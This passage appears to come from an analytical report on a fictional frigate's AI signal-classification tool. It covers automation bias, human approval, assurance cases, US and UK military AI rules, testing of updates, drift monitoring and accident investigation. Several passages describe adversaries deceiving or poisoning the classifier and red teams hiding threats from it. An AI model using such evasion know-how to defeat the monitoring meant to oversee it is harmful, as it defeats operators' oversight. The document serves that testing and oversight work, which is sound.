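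In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), the style of an explanation changed how much people relied on an AI but not how accurate they were. People who saw only the prediction were best at telling right predictions from wrong ones. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that written explanations worked best for people who had used AI before, but even they gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one 37 percent of the time and corrected a wrong answer 51 percent of the time.

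The best result for explanations comes from professionals who used them to check work they had already done. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, studied eight hospital specialists who mark brief disturbances in overnight sensor recordings of sleeping patients. When the specialists marked a recording themselves and then checked it with the AI, a transparent version improved their median score by about 30 percent over an opaque one. However, the sample was small, and the specialists were scored against the same marking standard the AI had learned from, which favours agreement with the AI. Checking afterwards also took longer, and most of the specialists preferred to have the AI's help from the start.

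In their review, Raees and Papangelis list showing an AI's uncertainty among the measures that had no effect, but they base this on a single experiment. Kraft and colleagues showed confidence scores together with other explanations, so the effect of the scores alone is unknown. Measures that make people think first did better in the review. These include second opinions and "cognitive forcing", such as making users commit to an answer before they see the advice. However, 20 of the 22 experiments used laypeople, and a crew under missile attack may have no time to think first.

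### Two minutes an alarm

The *Merrow*'s quiet watch produces about 39 alarms in four hours, one every six minutes. The jammed watch produces 107, or one every two minutes and a quarter. That sounds like enough time for a two-minute check, but alarms don't arrive evenly. If they come at random and every check takes the same time *s*, the average wait before the officer gets to an alarm is, in the long run,

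wait = *s* × ρ / (2(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the share of the watch that the officer spends checking. With two-minute checks, ρ is 0.33 on the quiet watch and the average wait is about half a minute. On the jammed watch ρ is 0.89, and the wait is more than eight minutes.

The real deadline is much shorter than either. A missile 9 kilometres away, travelling at 300 metres per second, arrives in 30 seconds. If the tool takes two seconds and the decoys need ten to take effect, the officer has 18 seconds to check the output. An officer who stops every check after 18 seconds hardly ever has others waiting, even under jamming. But that leaves time only to glance at another sensor, not to read an explanation.

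Time pressure also changes how people use advice. Rosbach and colleagues imposed it on the experts for half of the images. They scored reliance from 0, for ignoring the AI's estimate, to 1, for adopting it. An expert who estimates 40 percent alone, sees the AI's estimate of 60 percent and settles on 50 scores 0.5. The experts relied on the AI more under time pressure, and the difference was statistically significant. They didn't follow the AI into error more often, but when they did, their errors were larger than without time pressure.

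### Is an opaque tool acceptable if a human approves its output?

Human approval can catch an opaque tool's mistakes only if the approving officer has information that doesn't come from the tool, enough time to use it, the skill to judge it, and the authority to refuse. Many people who accept that a tool is opaque argue that this matters little as long as a human approves each action. They reason that the navy needs to understand its officers rather than its software, because the officers will stop the wrong actions.

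Jamming weakens the first of these. If the officer only sees the same receiver's data on another screen, an average alarm on the jammed watch still has a 7.5 percent chance of being real. At the navy's own costs, decoys are worth launching when that chance is above 2 percent. An officer with no other information should therefore approve every alarm, so requiring approval only adds delay.

A separate sensor changes this. Suppose a camera or a radar in another band is unaffected by the jammer and shows a contact for 90 percent of real threats and 10 percent of harmless emitters.

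| Jammed watch (illustrative averages) | Real threats | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second sensor shows a contact | 7.2 | 9.9 | 42% |
| Second sensor shows nothing | 0.8 | 89.1 | 0.9% |

The officer can now dismiss about 90 of the 107 alarms, because each has a less than 2 percent chance of being real. The total penalty for the watch falls from 199 to 150, even though 0.8 more threats get through. The remaining alarms each have a 42 percent chance of being real, which is far too low for firing a missile, where the navy wanted 95 percent certainty. For that, the officer needs even stronger evidence, such as a visual identification.

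If the officer only reviews alarms, a second sensor doesn't help with the two threats that the tool misses altogether on that watch. Requiring approval can stop a wrong action, but it doesn't help when nobody has proposed a response to a threat. Somebody has to search the other sensors whether or not the tool has sounded an alarm.

Commanders ashore can also mistake three frigates' reports of the same missile boat for three independent confirmations. If three tools each mislabel 3 percent of harmless radars and their errors are independent, all three will mislabel the same harmless radar about once in 37,000 times. But copies of the same software tend to share their errors, so the true figure could be close to 3 percent. Reports to commanders should therefore state which sensors and software were used, as well as how many ships reported.

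The second premise is that the officer has enough time, and 18 seconds is enough only if the independent information is already on display. Skill is harder to establish, because the officer must be able to judge a signal without the tool and be right often enough that rejecting the tool's answer is better than accepting it. The cadets showed this skill with visible aircraft, but nobody has publicly shown that officers have it when reading jammed radar signals.

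An officer can have formal authority to refuse an alarm but little freedom to use it. If refusing a real alarm leads to an inquiry but wasting a decoy on a false one has no consequences, approving everything is the safest choice for the officer's career. Kahn and colleagues note that standing procedures can also tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The fault then lies with the senior officers who wrote the procedures, and training the operator won't fix it. Horowitz and Kahn mention the Patriot missile accidents of 2003, in which established practice favoured the automated settings.

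Defenders of the tool can reasonably reply that the crew would miss more threats without it. Suppose that the crew, working by hand under jamming, finds 5 of the 10 threats and raises 20 false alarms. Its total penalty is 270, compared with 199 for the tool. With the same 20 false alarms, the crew would do better than the tool only if it missed fewer than 3.6 threats in 10. The experiments on pathologists and drone alerts also found higher overall accuracy with AI, despite the new errors it caused.

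This reply justifies using the tool to trigger decoys, but it doesn't support the argument from approval, because it would hold equally well if no human approved anything. A navy that relies on this reply should state that its safety case rests on the tool's measured error rates, and should count the officer as a safeguard only where a second source of information exists. It also needs to know how well its crews do by hand, and few navies will know that unless their crews practise.

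### How much to delegate

Arrangements differ mainly in what happens if the officer does nothing, which on a busy watch will be often.

| Arrangement | If the officer does nothing | Possible use on the *Merrow* | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Nothing is launched | Firing missiles | Real alarms wait in a queue |
| Default with veto | Decoys launch after 18 seconds | Decoys, when a second sensor is working | Officers stop vetoing and the decoys run out |
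| Automatic action within limits | Decoys launch at once, up to a cap | Threats too close for an 18-second check | An enemy can trigger launches on purpose |
| Manual work | Nothing is launched | Conditions outside the tool's stated limits | The crew may be out of practice |

The default should be the cheaper mistake, which means launching for decoys and holding fire for missiles.

The threshold for launching even a decoy should rise as the supply falls, because the last ten decoys are worth more than the first ten. If the ship carries 60 and launches one for every alarm, it will run out after two and a quarter hours of the jammed watch. An enemy can make it run out sooner by transmitting imitation seeker signals, 20 of which would trigger about 19 more launches.

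A cap on launches helps for the same reason. Other limits should depend on things the crew can measure without the tool's classifier, such as the noise level, the number of decoys left, or whether the second sensor shows a contact. The tool's confidence is a poor limit by itself, because a new emitter or deliberate deception can produce a wrong label with 99 percent confidence.

The *Merrow*'s written task allows only the first and last rows of the table, because it states that the tool cannot launch anything. Moving to either middle row would change the task, so the navy would have to approve the tool again.

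The command should also decide before the voyage when the crew will move down the table. The rule should use measurements, because the crew is least able to judge the tool's reliability during an attack. For example, the crew might switch to manual work when noise exceeds ten times the signal, or when the share of signals marked "unknown" rises from its usual 5 percent to 15 percent. Somebody other than the busiest officer should watch those figures. The command should also write down when the crew can return to the tool, or they may switch it on again at the first quiet minute.

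### Practising without the tool

Crews can fall back on manual work only if they can still do it. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) surveyed 66 civilian seafarers, about half of them captains or watch officers, on an assistant for avoiding collisions. Several feared that junior officers would no longer learn to judge traffic for themselves, and some worried about jamming and faulty sensors. These are opinions, and the assistant in the survey never gave wrong advice, so we can't tell from the answers how much the seafarers would have relied on it. Their average trust was also the same for a simple encounter and a crowded, ambiguous one, which is another reason not to use trust scores to set rules.

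A navy can measure how much a crew depends on the tool by having it work through recorded watches with the tool switched off, then repeating the exercise some months later with new recordings. Small drills will reveal only large declines. If a crew misses 15 of 50 threats by hand in January and 25 of 50 in December, the difference is barely large enough to be unlikely to be due to chance.

Drills with the tool switched on matter as much, and the tool should be wrong in some of them. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. On quiet watches the *Merrow*'s tool misses a threat only once every two watches, and the crew may never hear about it, so officers could serve for months without knowingly seeing a miss. Instructors can give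 them that experience by making the tool miss some threats and raise some false alarms, then telling the officers afterwards where it was wrong. Instructors need many examples before they judge an individual, because the officer who accepted 14 of 20 wrong labels could have a true over-reliance rate of anything from about 48 to 86 percent.

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (July 2026), Wood uses his comparison with dog handlers to propose a programme in which users join a system while engineers are still training it. They learn what data it was trained on, watch it make mistakes, and try to trick or break it themselves. They stay with it in the field and during repairs, and have a say when engineers retrain it. He claims that the "feel" users gain for a system this way matters more than transparency.

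Wood acknowledges that the comparison with dogs has limits. A networked AI can repeat a mistake across many platforms, while a dog's mistake affects only that dog. Dogs fail out of fear or frenzy, whereas AI systems fail because of bad data, programming errors or enemy electronic warfare. Handlers may also grow too attached to a machine. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

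The part about breaking the system is the most convincing. Officers who spend two weeks with the red team see hundreds of wrong labels, each followed immediately by the right answer, which seldom happens at sea. The "feel" is more doubtful, because a classifier can report 99 percent confidence whether it is right or wrong, whereas a handler can see a dog hesitate.

Nobody has tested the proposal, but a navy could do so fairly cheaply. It would randomly assign 40 officers, half to two weeks of training alongside the engineers and the red team and half to an ordinary course of the same length. It would then use the same recorded signals, including a kind of jamming that neither group had seen, to compare how much each group over-relied or under-relied on the system. The navy should repeat the test after the next software update, because a handler who knows version 3.2 well may expect version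 3.3 to fail in the same situations.

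## Approving the tool and approving it again after updates

A senior official has to approve version 3.2 before the *Merrow*'s officers rely on it at sea. By then the navy has a data card, test scores, a red team's report and the results of drills, each covering a different part of the tool's performance. The official has to judge whether together they justify one particular use. When version 3.3 arrives a few months later, the official has to judge how much of that evidence still applies.

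### Joining the evidence

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use in stated conditions. In *T&E of Cognitive EW*, Tate (2020) adapted the idea to electronic warfare systems that learn. "A pile of evidence is not an argument," he wrote in the briefing for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon.

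Engineers have traditionally justified approving a system with exhaustive tests, mathematical proof, designed experiments, monitors that watch the software as it runs, or a trained operator who can step in. Tate explains why most of these are weaker evidence when the system learns. Such a system has too many possible states to test them all, and testers may not know which factors matter. A monitor is more software to test, and working with a human adds more conditions to test. Somebody therefore has to explain how several incomplete kinds of evidence support the same conclusion.

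Tate recommends starting with the argument that would convince the official, then working out what evidence it needs, and then which measurements, instruments and test ranges would provide that evidence. If the navy wants to argue that alarms reach the *Merrow*'s screen within two seconds, it needs a recorder on the display and a clock synchronised with the receiver's. If it instead builds its argument from whatever data the trials produced, it may find that the display times were never recorded.

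For the *Merrow*, the claim might be that officers can use version 3.2 to decide when to launch decoys. The claim would apply under the conditions in the task statement, including its limits on signal density and jamming. The rest of the case might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence (illustrative) | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned the emitters, not the recordings | Its score holds when testers withhold whole days and receivers | Two of the 12 seekers appear in one session only |
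| It raises alarms for at least 95% of threats without jamming | 95 of 100 independent trials | The true rate could be as low as 90% |
| It raises alarms for at least 80% under jamming | 80 of 100 independent trials | The true rate could be as low as 72% |
| Deliberate deception hides at most 20% of threats | The worst attack hid 19% when the red team had only public information | It hid 45% when the team had a similar receiver |
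| Officers can dismiss most false alarms | Drills with a second sensor | Nobody has run the drill with that sensor out of action |

The trial results match the task statement exactly, but 100 trials leave too wide a margin of error to establish it. A tool has to exceed its required performance for a test of affordable size to show that it meets the requirement. In this case, 93 trials with only one miss would have been enough to support the 95 percent claim.

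The official can send the tool back, or approve a weaker claim of 90 percent without jamming and 72 percent with it. The weaker claim may be good enough. If the tool missed 28 percent of threats under jamming and its false alarm rate stayed at 10 percent, the harm over the jammed watch would equal that of 239 false alarms, compared with 270 for the crew working by hand. That comparison supports using the tool only for decoys, so the approval should not cover missiles.

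The deception claim assumes that the enemy has no similar receiver, and no test can check this. The case should name the intelligence officer responsible for that assumption and state that the approval lapses if the assumption turns out to be false.

Tate also wants testers to go through every input that could make the system fail, whether an enemy, the environment or a teammate is the cause. For perception, his list covers sensors, algorithms, stored data and training data. Going through the *Merrow*'s case this way shows that nothing in the table covers the ship's threat library, which an intruder could corrupt ashore. But the briefing is a plan for building such cases, and its one case study concerns software for analysing brain scans, so it contains no evidence that officials make better decisions about jammers by using them.

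### What the American rules cover

The Pentagon's rules, spread over several documents, require much of the same evidence. The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing of AI, in force since December 2024, requires testers to test the model as it changes and to continue testing once the system is in service. They must also consider whether compressing a model to fit a particular computer has changed its behaviour.

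The manual covers classifiers like the *Merrow*'s, which learn from labelled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI, and no revision appears to have come out by early December 2026. This is a large gap for electronic warfare, because Tate counts reinforcement learning among the technologies behind cognitive systems. One obvious use is a jammer that learns by trial and error which signal works best.

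Such a jammer would still need testing. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon system to be tested realistically against opponents who adapt. Testers lack the manual's detailed procedure for these tests.

The directive also requires two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. If the *Merrow* were American, whether the tool needed this approval would depend on what the navy connected it to.

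| What the tool does | How the directive seems to treat it | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Raises an alarm and nothing more | Outside the directive, unless the tool is part of a weapon system | No |
| Ranks targets for a missile, and an officer selects the target | Semi-autonomous weapon system | No |
| Fires at incoming missiles, and an officer can stop it | Supervised defence of a crewed ship | No |
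| Jams enemy radars without asking | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | No |
| Fires missiles at ships it selects itself | Autonomous weapon system | Yes, twice |

The exemption covers autonomous weapons that apply "non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets", provided they comply with a separate directive on non-lethal weapons. A jammer that blinds a missile battery's radar fits that description, although the exemption doesn't mention jamming. Lawyers would have to check the separate directive before relying on the exemption.

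An exempt jammer still needs testing and a legal review, and Pentagon guidance must require the programme to document why it is exempt. But it skips review by the three officials who would otherwise verify, for instance, that its design accounts for risks to people who aren't targets. The exemption depends on the kind of force and the target, but non-lethal force can still cause deaths. If the jammer mistakes an airport's radar for a hostile one and jams it, two airliners could collide. The exemption makes sense for a ship protecting itself in the open ocean, but it is harder to justify for a powerful jammer that chooses its own targets near civilian air routes.

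The deputy secretary of defense can waive a review that the directive requires in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since addressed notification of these waivers in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

### An overdue directive

These rules may be about to change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. No new version appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. An unpublished update could exist. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains that the law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of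 a change, but that notice would not necessarily make the text public.

Worried about the pace, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the defense secretary in a letter what would protect troops and allies if the revision compressed testing or curtailed human judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). The memorandum does require "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification", and it ordered standard methods for these within 120 days. It also calls for AI systems to be robust, which it defines as maintaining a level of performance even outside their intended operating conditions. An assurance case can't show this, because its evidence covers only stated conditions. The *Merrow*'s navy could show at most that the tool warns the crew when it leaves those conditions.

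Another clause requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A navy could enforce this with digital signatures. The supplier delivers version 3.3, the navy tests it and signs the file with its own key, and the ship's computer rejects any file without that signature.

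This also helps an auditor, because the version on the ship stays the one the official approved. But a supplier who discovers a dangerous fault can't switch the tool off and has to persuade the navy to act. That is probably the better arrangement, since a tool that shuts down during an attack could do more harm than the fault, but the contract should require the supplier to report faults within hours.

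Congress may also widen the directive's scope. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. Under either approach, a tool that ranks threats for a missile crew but does not fire weapons could face closer scrutiny.

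### Fewer testers

Much of the public evidence about American electronic warfare comes from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work that affected the Pentagon's ability to deploy the best systems quickly.

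The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results a year later. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The Office of Senator Warren (2026), citing GAO, reports that authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, while programmes under oversight fell from 265 to 173. Not counting military staff, the number of programmes per post rose from about two to nearly six.

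The office oversees few of the programmes on the Pentagon's fast track for new weapons, the "middle tier". In February 2026 it oversaw 15 of roughly 110, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this oversight. GAO has asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require it.

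None of this proves that a faulty electronic warfare tool has reached a crew, and the services still run their own tests. But DOT&E was the office that called the *Bainbridge*'s upgrade useless until the Navy fixed it, and a programme manager with a deadline has less reason to say that about their own product.

### Britain's safety cases

Britain relies more openly on structured arguments. Its Ministry of Defence has long required a safety case (an assurance case about accidents) for military equipment. In November 2024 it issued *JSP 936*, a directive on dependable AI that applies across the ministry, not only to weapons. A tool that only raises alarms would therefore come under *JSP 936* but could fall outside the American directive.

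British experience also shows how such arguments can fail. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard, although the aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was already safe because it had flown for some 30 years.

A developer who wants to sell version 3.3 has the same temptation. The *Merrow*'s navy could pay a separate team to write the strongest case against approval, and give it to the official along with the developer's argument. This costs more and takes longer, but a reviewer who only checks the developer's argument for errors is unlikely to notice what it leaves out.

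### Legal reviews and who answers for an error

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States isn't, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews whenever a service acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system.

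The article doesn't prescribe a review method or require states to publish their reviews, and no international body checks them. It is also unsettled whether software that only advises a crew counts as a means of warfare. A cautious navy would still review such software once its output helps someone decide whom to attack.

The legal reviewer needs the same figures as the approving official. When a second sensor supports an alarm during a jammed watch, there is a 42 percent chance that the alarm is real. A lawyer might consider that enough to allow decoys but not a missile. If the navy later extends the tool from warning to targeting, the old legal review does not cover the new use.

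If a wrong label leads to the deaths of civilians, the state is responsible for any violation its armed forces committed. But a reasonable mistake about a target may not be a violation, and criminal charges against an individual usually require proof of intent or knowledge. So it is possible that nobody broke the law, even if the error was foreseeable from the test results. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the American directive an inadequate response to several concerns, including accountability.

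The directive requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care, and requires combatant commanders to use them in ways consistent with their testing and approval. NSPM-11 also holds commanders and agency heads accountable, but the obligations listed under its "Accountability" heading concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, and do not cover errors such as misidentifying a radar.

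In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that military contractors are not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about.

An assurance case can make responsibility clearer, because it records what each person knew. The supplier should be held responsible for a fault it concealed, and the official for approving a use that the evidence didn't support. A captain should be held responsible for running the tool under heavier jamming than the approval allowed. An officer who had 18 seconds to decide and no second sensor should probably bear little responsibility.

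### What an update changes

An engineer can add an entry to a threat library without changing the other entries. Retraining a neural network, however, changes weights that all 40 radar types share.

An update can stop an alarm from sounding even if it doesn't change the existing scores. Suppose a weak signal from a missile seeker gets a combined probability of 3 percent across all the threat types. The alarm sounds because this is above the *Merrow*'s 2 percent threshold. Version 3.3 then adds a new ferry radar, which this signal happens to resemble. If this addition doubles the total in the softmax formula, the probability of every older type halves. The combined threat probability falls to 1.5 percent, so the officer gets no alarm.

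Retraining also involves some chance. According to the Pentagon's manual, training on the same data several times can produce different models. A supplier who promises that version 3.3 is "the same model with one more radar" can't know that without testing it.

The Department of Defense's directive requires a new senior review for a previously approved weapon if the modified version differs so substantially in its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures that it falls outside the earlier approval. The directive sets no threshold for a substantial difference. A navy can set its own in the assurance case, for example by requiring a new approval whenever an update changes the tool's answers for more than 1 percent of a fixed set of signals, or for any missile seeker signal.

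A tool that learns during a mission has no fixed version to approve. Ten frigates that sail with identical copies may return with ten different models, each adapted to the signals its ship received. Tate points out that testers, who traditionally judge a system as it is today, would also have to predict what such a tool might become. An enemy could also influence what the tool becomes by transmitting signals for it to learn from.

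The simplest approach is to freeze the weights at sea and retrain ashore. The tool then can't adapt to a new jamming technique in the middle of a battle, which is the main attraction of cognitive systems. A compromise is to let a second copy learn in the background while the frozen one raises the alarms. The crew could switch to the second copy only after it passed an automatic test on stored signals. That test would protect performance on familiar threats, but it couldn't show that what the copy had just learned was correct.

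### Four ways to handle an update

| Method | What it can establish | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Full retest: repeat the trials on a range | Whether the new version supports the original claim | It can take months |
| Regression test: replay stored signals through both versions | Which answers the update changed | It finds nothing outside the stored collection |
| Staged release: install on one ship first | How the new version handles real traffic | Few errors come to light, and threats are rare |
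| Rollback: return to the previous version | Nothing, but it limits the damage | It also brings back the old version's weaknesses |

Testers can run a regression test on every update, but overall accuracy can hide serious new errors. Suppose versions 3.2 and 3.3 process the same 1,000 stored signals. Both identify the same 930 correctly and get the same 20 wrong. Only version 3.3 is right on another 30, and only version 3.2 is right on the remaining 20. Accuracy therefore rises from 95 to 96 percent with the update. If the 20 new errors are all on signals from one missile seeker and the 30 improvements are all on signals from ferries, the navy should reject the update. Testers should also keep adding signals that the developers haven't seen.

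In a staged release, the navy can reduce the risk further by running version 3.3 silently beside 3.2 and recording the signals that the two versions label differently. Analysts can then concentrate on confirming what those signals were. This test shows how the new version would have labelled them, but not how a crew would have responded to its alarms.

Rolling back an update works only if somebody has practised it. Version 3.2 may be unable to read a settings file that 3.3 has rewritten, and the officers may have trained on the new screen. If the navy installed 3.3 because 3.2 misses a new seeker, rolling back exposes the ship to that seeker again.

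The size of the change should decide which tests and safeguards an update needs. For a new library entry, a regression test and a working rollback may be enough. A retrained model also needs fresh trials on the emitter types most like the new one, followed by a staged release. A new kind of network, or a new use such as targeting, needs a full retest and a new approval.

### Waiting or hurrying

Supporters of faster approval can point to the crews who sail with old software while they wait. An urgent change to the F-35's library already takes days or weeks, and an opponent can change a radar's waveform in software much sooner. The Pentagon is pushing for speed in software generally. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer signed guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" that took effect on 8 September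 2026.

Those who want more testing reply that an untested model can be worse than an outdated one, and that a faulty update reaches every ship at once. Both sides are right about the harm they describe, so the choice depends on numbers that a navy can at least estimate.

Suppose an enemy introduces a new seeker mode, and version 3.2 now misses 30 threats in 100. Version 3.3 should miss only 10, but there is a 20 percent chance that it has a serious fault that would make it miss 60. A ten-day test would show whether it has the fault, and if it does, the navy would keep version 3.2.

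| Average threats missed per 100 (illustrative) | During the ten days | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Install version 3.3 at once | 20 | 20 |
| Test first | 30 | 14 |

Installing the update at once stops 10 more threats in every 100 during the test period, while testing first stops 6 more in every 100 afterwards. If threats arrive at a steady rate, testing first is better only if the fault would otherwise stay hidden for more than about 17 days after the end of the test. On these figures, a navy that can detect a fault and roll back the update within a week should install it at once. In peacetime, the navy should test first, because delay does almost no harm when nobody is firing missiles.

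The calculation gives every missed threat the same weight, so it leaves out the extra danger of a fault shared by all ten frigates. Installing the update on only half the fleet would reduce that danger. The 20 percent figure is a guess unless the navy has recorded how many earlier updates were faulty.

Better preparation can also shorten the test. In December 2025 GAO urged the Pentagon to involve testers when programmes first plan their purchases, to test in repeated small rounds, and to use digital twins. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. For the *Merrow*, having the stored signals, the digital twin and the acceptance limits ready before the enemy's new mode appears might cut the test from ten days to two.

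### Watching for a rise in errors

Approval depends on a forecast, so someone has to check whether the forecast is still accurate. The directive requires a process for monitoring changes in the environment, the data and the use that could cause failures. This process must be in place before an autonomous weapon that needs senior review enters service, but the directive doesn't specify the method.

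A simple rule for the *Merrow* is to wait until analysts have confirmed or refuted 40 of the tool's identifications, and to raise an alarm if three or more were wrong. Suppose the error rate is the 2 percent that the navy forecast. The probability of exactly *k* errors in 40 independent identifications is

C(40, *k*) × 0.02^*k* × 0.98^(40 − *k*)

where C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* are wrong. This gives 44.6 percent for no errors, 36.4 percent for one and 14.5 percent for two. The remaining 4.6 percent is the chance that the rule sounds although nothing has changed. If the error rate has risen to 12 percent, as in the earlier example with unknown emitters, the rule catches it about 87 percent of the time.

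| Errors in 40 that raise an alarm | Sounds wrongly at a 2% error rate | Catches a rise to 5% | Catches a rise to 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 19% | 60% | 96% |
| 3 or more | 4.6% | 32% | 87% |
| 4 or more | 0.8% | 14% | 72% |

No version of the rule is good at detecting a rise in the error rate to 5 percent. Detecting a rise that small takes more confirmed identifications, which are hard to get. If analysts can confirm only one identification in 20, the tool makes 800 identifications before the rule can be applied once. At a 12 percent error rate, about 96 of those would be wrong, and the analysts would know of about five.

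On a watch with 1,000 signals, 800 identifications take a little over three hours, plus however long the analysts need. But nearly all of those signals are harmless, so to watch for missed threats, the navy would have to apply the rule only to signals from threats. The *Merrow* receives about 10 of those per watch, so 800 would take about 80 watches, or more than 13 days at sea.

Ten frigates with the same version could pool their results and reach 40 confirmations after 80 identifications each. If each ship applied the rule separately, each round would carry a 37 percent chance of at least one false alarm. But a fault that appears only in one ship's waters can disappear in the fleet's average. The navy could use the pooled figure to decide whether to roll back the update, and the separate figures to decide where analysts should look first.

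The signals that analysts can confirm are also an unrepresentative sample. A ferry broadcasts its name and position, so checking the tool's label takes seconds, while a warship trying to hide may never be confirmed. The tool could label every ferry correctly and still fail on every new seeker. The navy should therefore set a quota of checks for each group of emitters and send aircraft or other sensors to confirm some of the difficult ones, even when nothing seems wrong.

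## Investigating a misidentification

With luck, the navy will find a tool's errors through routine checks before they do any harm. Otherwise, an investigation may begin after a missile has hit the wrong target.

Two cases have enough public evidence to show how investigators work. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down another Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The public records don't show a learned model at fault in either case. The Patriot software classified the Tornado using criteria written by people, and the published findings on the *Gettysburg* concern faulty equipment and a crew that didn't know about the faults. But a learned model would have depended on much the same equipment and crews.

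### Working back from the missile

Suppose the *Merrow*'s navy has extended its tool to targeting, and the ship's missile hits a ferry that the screen had labeled a missile boat. The investigator starts with the ferry's identity, which nobody disputes, and works back to the signal the antenna received.

| Stage | What the investigator establishes | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Command response | Who could have stopped the shot, and when they learned of it | Compare the times of orders with the missile's flight time |
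| Human decision | What the officer knew, and what the rules and training encouraged | Show other officers the same screen for the same number of seconds |
| Display | What the screen showed, including faults and missing data | Compare the saved screen with the tool's output |
| Identification | Which label the tool gave, and on what grounds | Rerun the same software on the same input |
| Sensor input | What reached the antenna, and what should have but didn't | Compare the recording with the ferry's real radar and position |

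At each stage, the investigator asks whether the output was right given the input, and whether a different output would have prevented the shot. If the ferry carried the same radar as the missile boat, the tool may have named the radar correctly and still misled the officer. If eight of ten other officers also fire when shown the same screen, replacing the officer on watch won't prevent the next accident.

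Any one of several corrections might have saved the ferry, so an investigator shouldn't stop at the first fault. In an MIT thesis, McCarthy analysed the Tornado's loss with STAMP, an accident model developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. STAMP treats an accident as a failure of control across a whole organisation, not just a chain of broken parts. The analysis therefore includes people who had no part in the shot, such as the planners who chose the aircraft's route home.

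Investigators also have to guard against hindsight, because they know the target was a ferry and the officer didn't. They can list what was on the screen and what came over the radio at each moment before judging what the officer should have concluded. They should examine days when nothing went wrong, too. If the ship sailed for a week with the same fault and fired at nobody, the fault alone doesn't explain the accident, although the accident might not have happened without it.

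### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, GMT, Tornado ZG710 was returning from Iraq and had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery nearby was watching for ballistic missiles. Its screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's transmissions, coming straight towards the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer to identify themselves, and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

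The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF board of inquiry. The board had the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses, so it could examine every stage of the accident.

Senior officers had little chance to stop the shot, because the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. Their own battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly.

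The crew had about a minute to decide, and their rules of engagement allowed them to fire. The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Crews had trained for generic threats but had too little training on Iraq's weapons and on false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The symbol on the screen matched the software's classification, so the error began earlier. The software identified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles available anywhere in the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known Iraqi threat. Widening the ranges in a threat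 library also makes it more likely that something harmless will match a threat.

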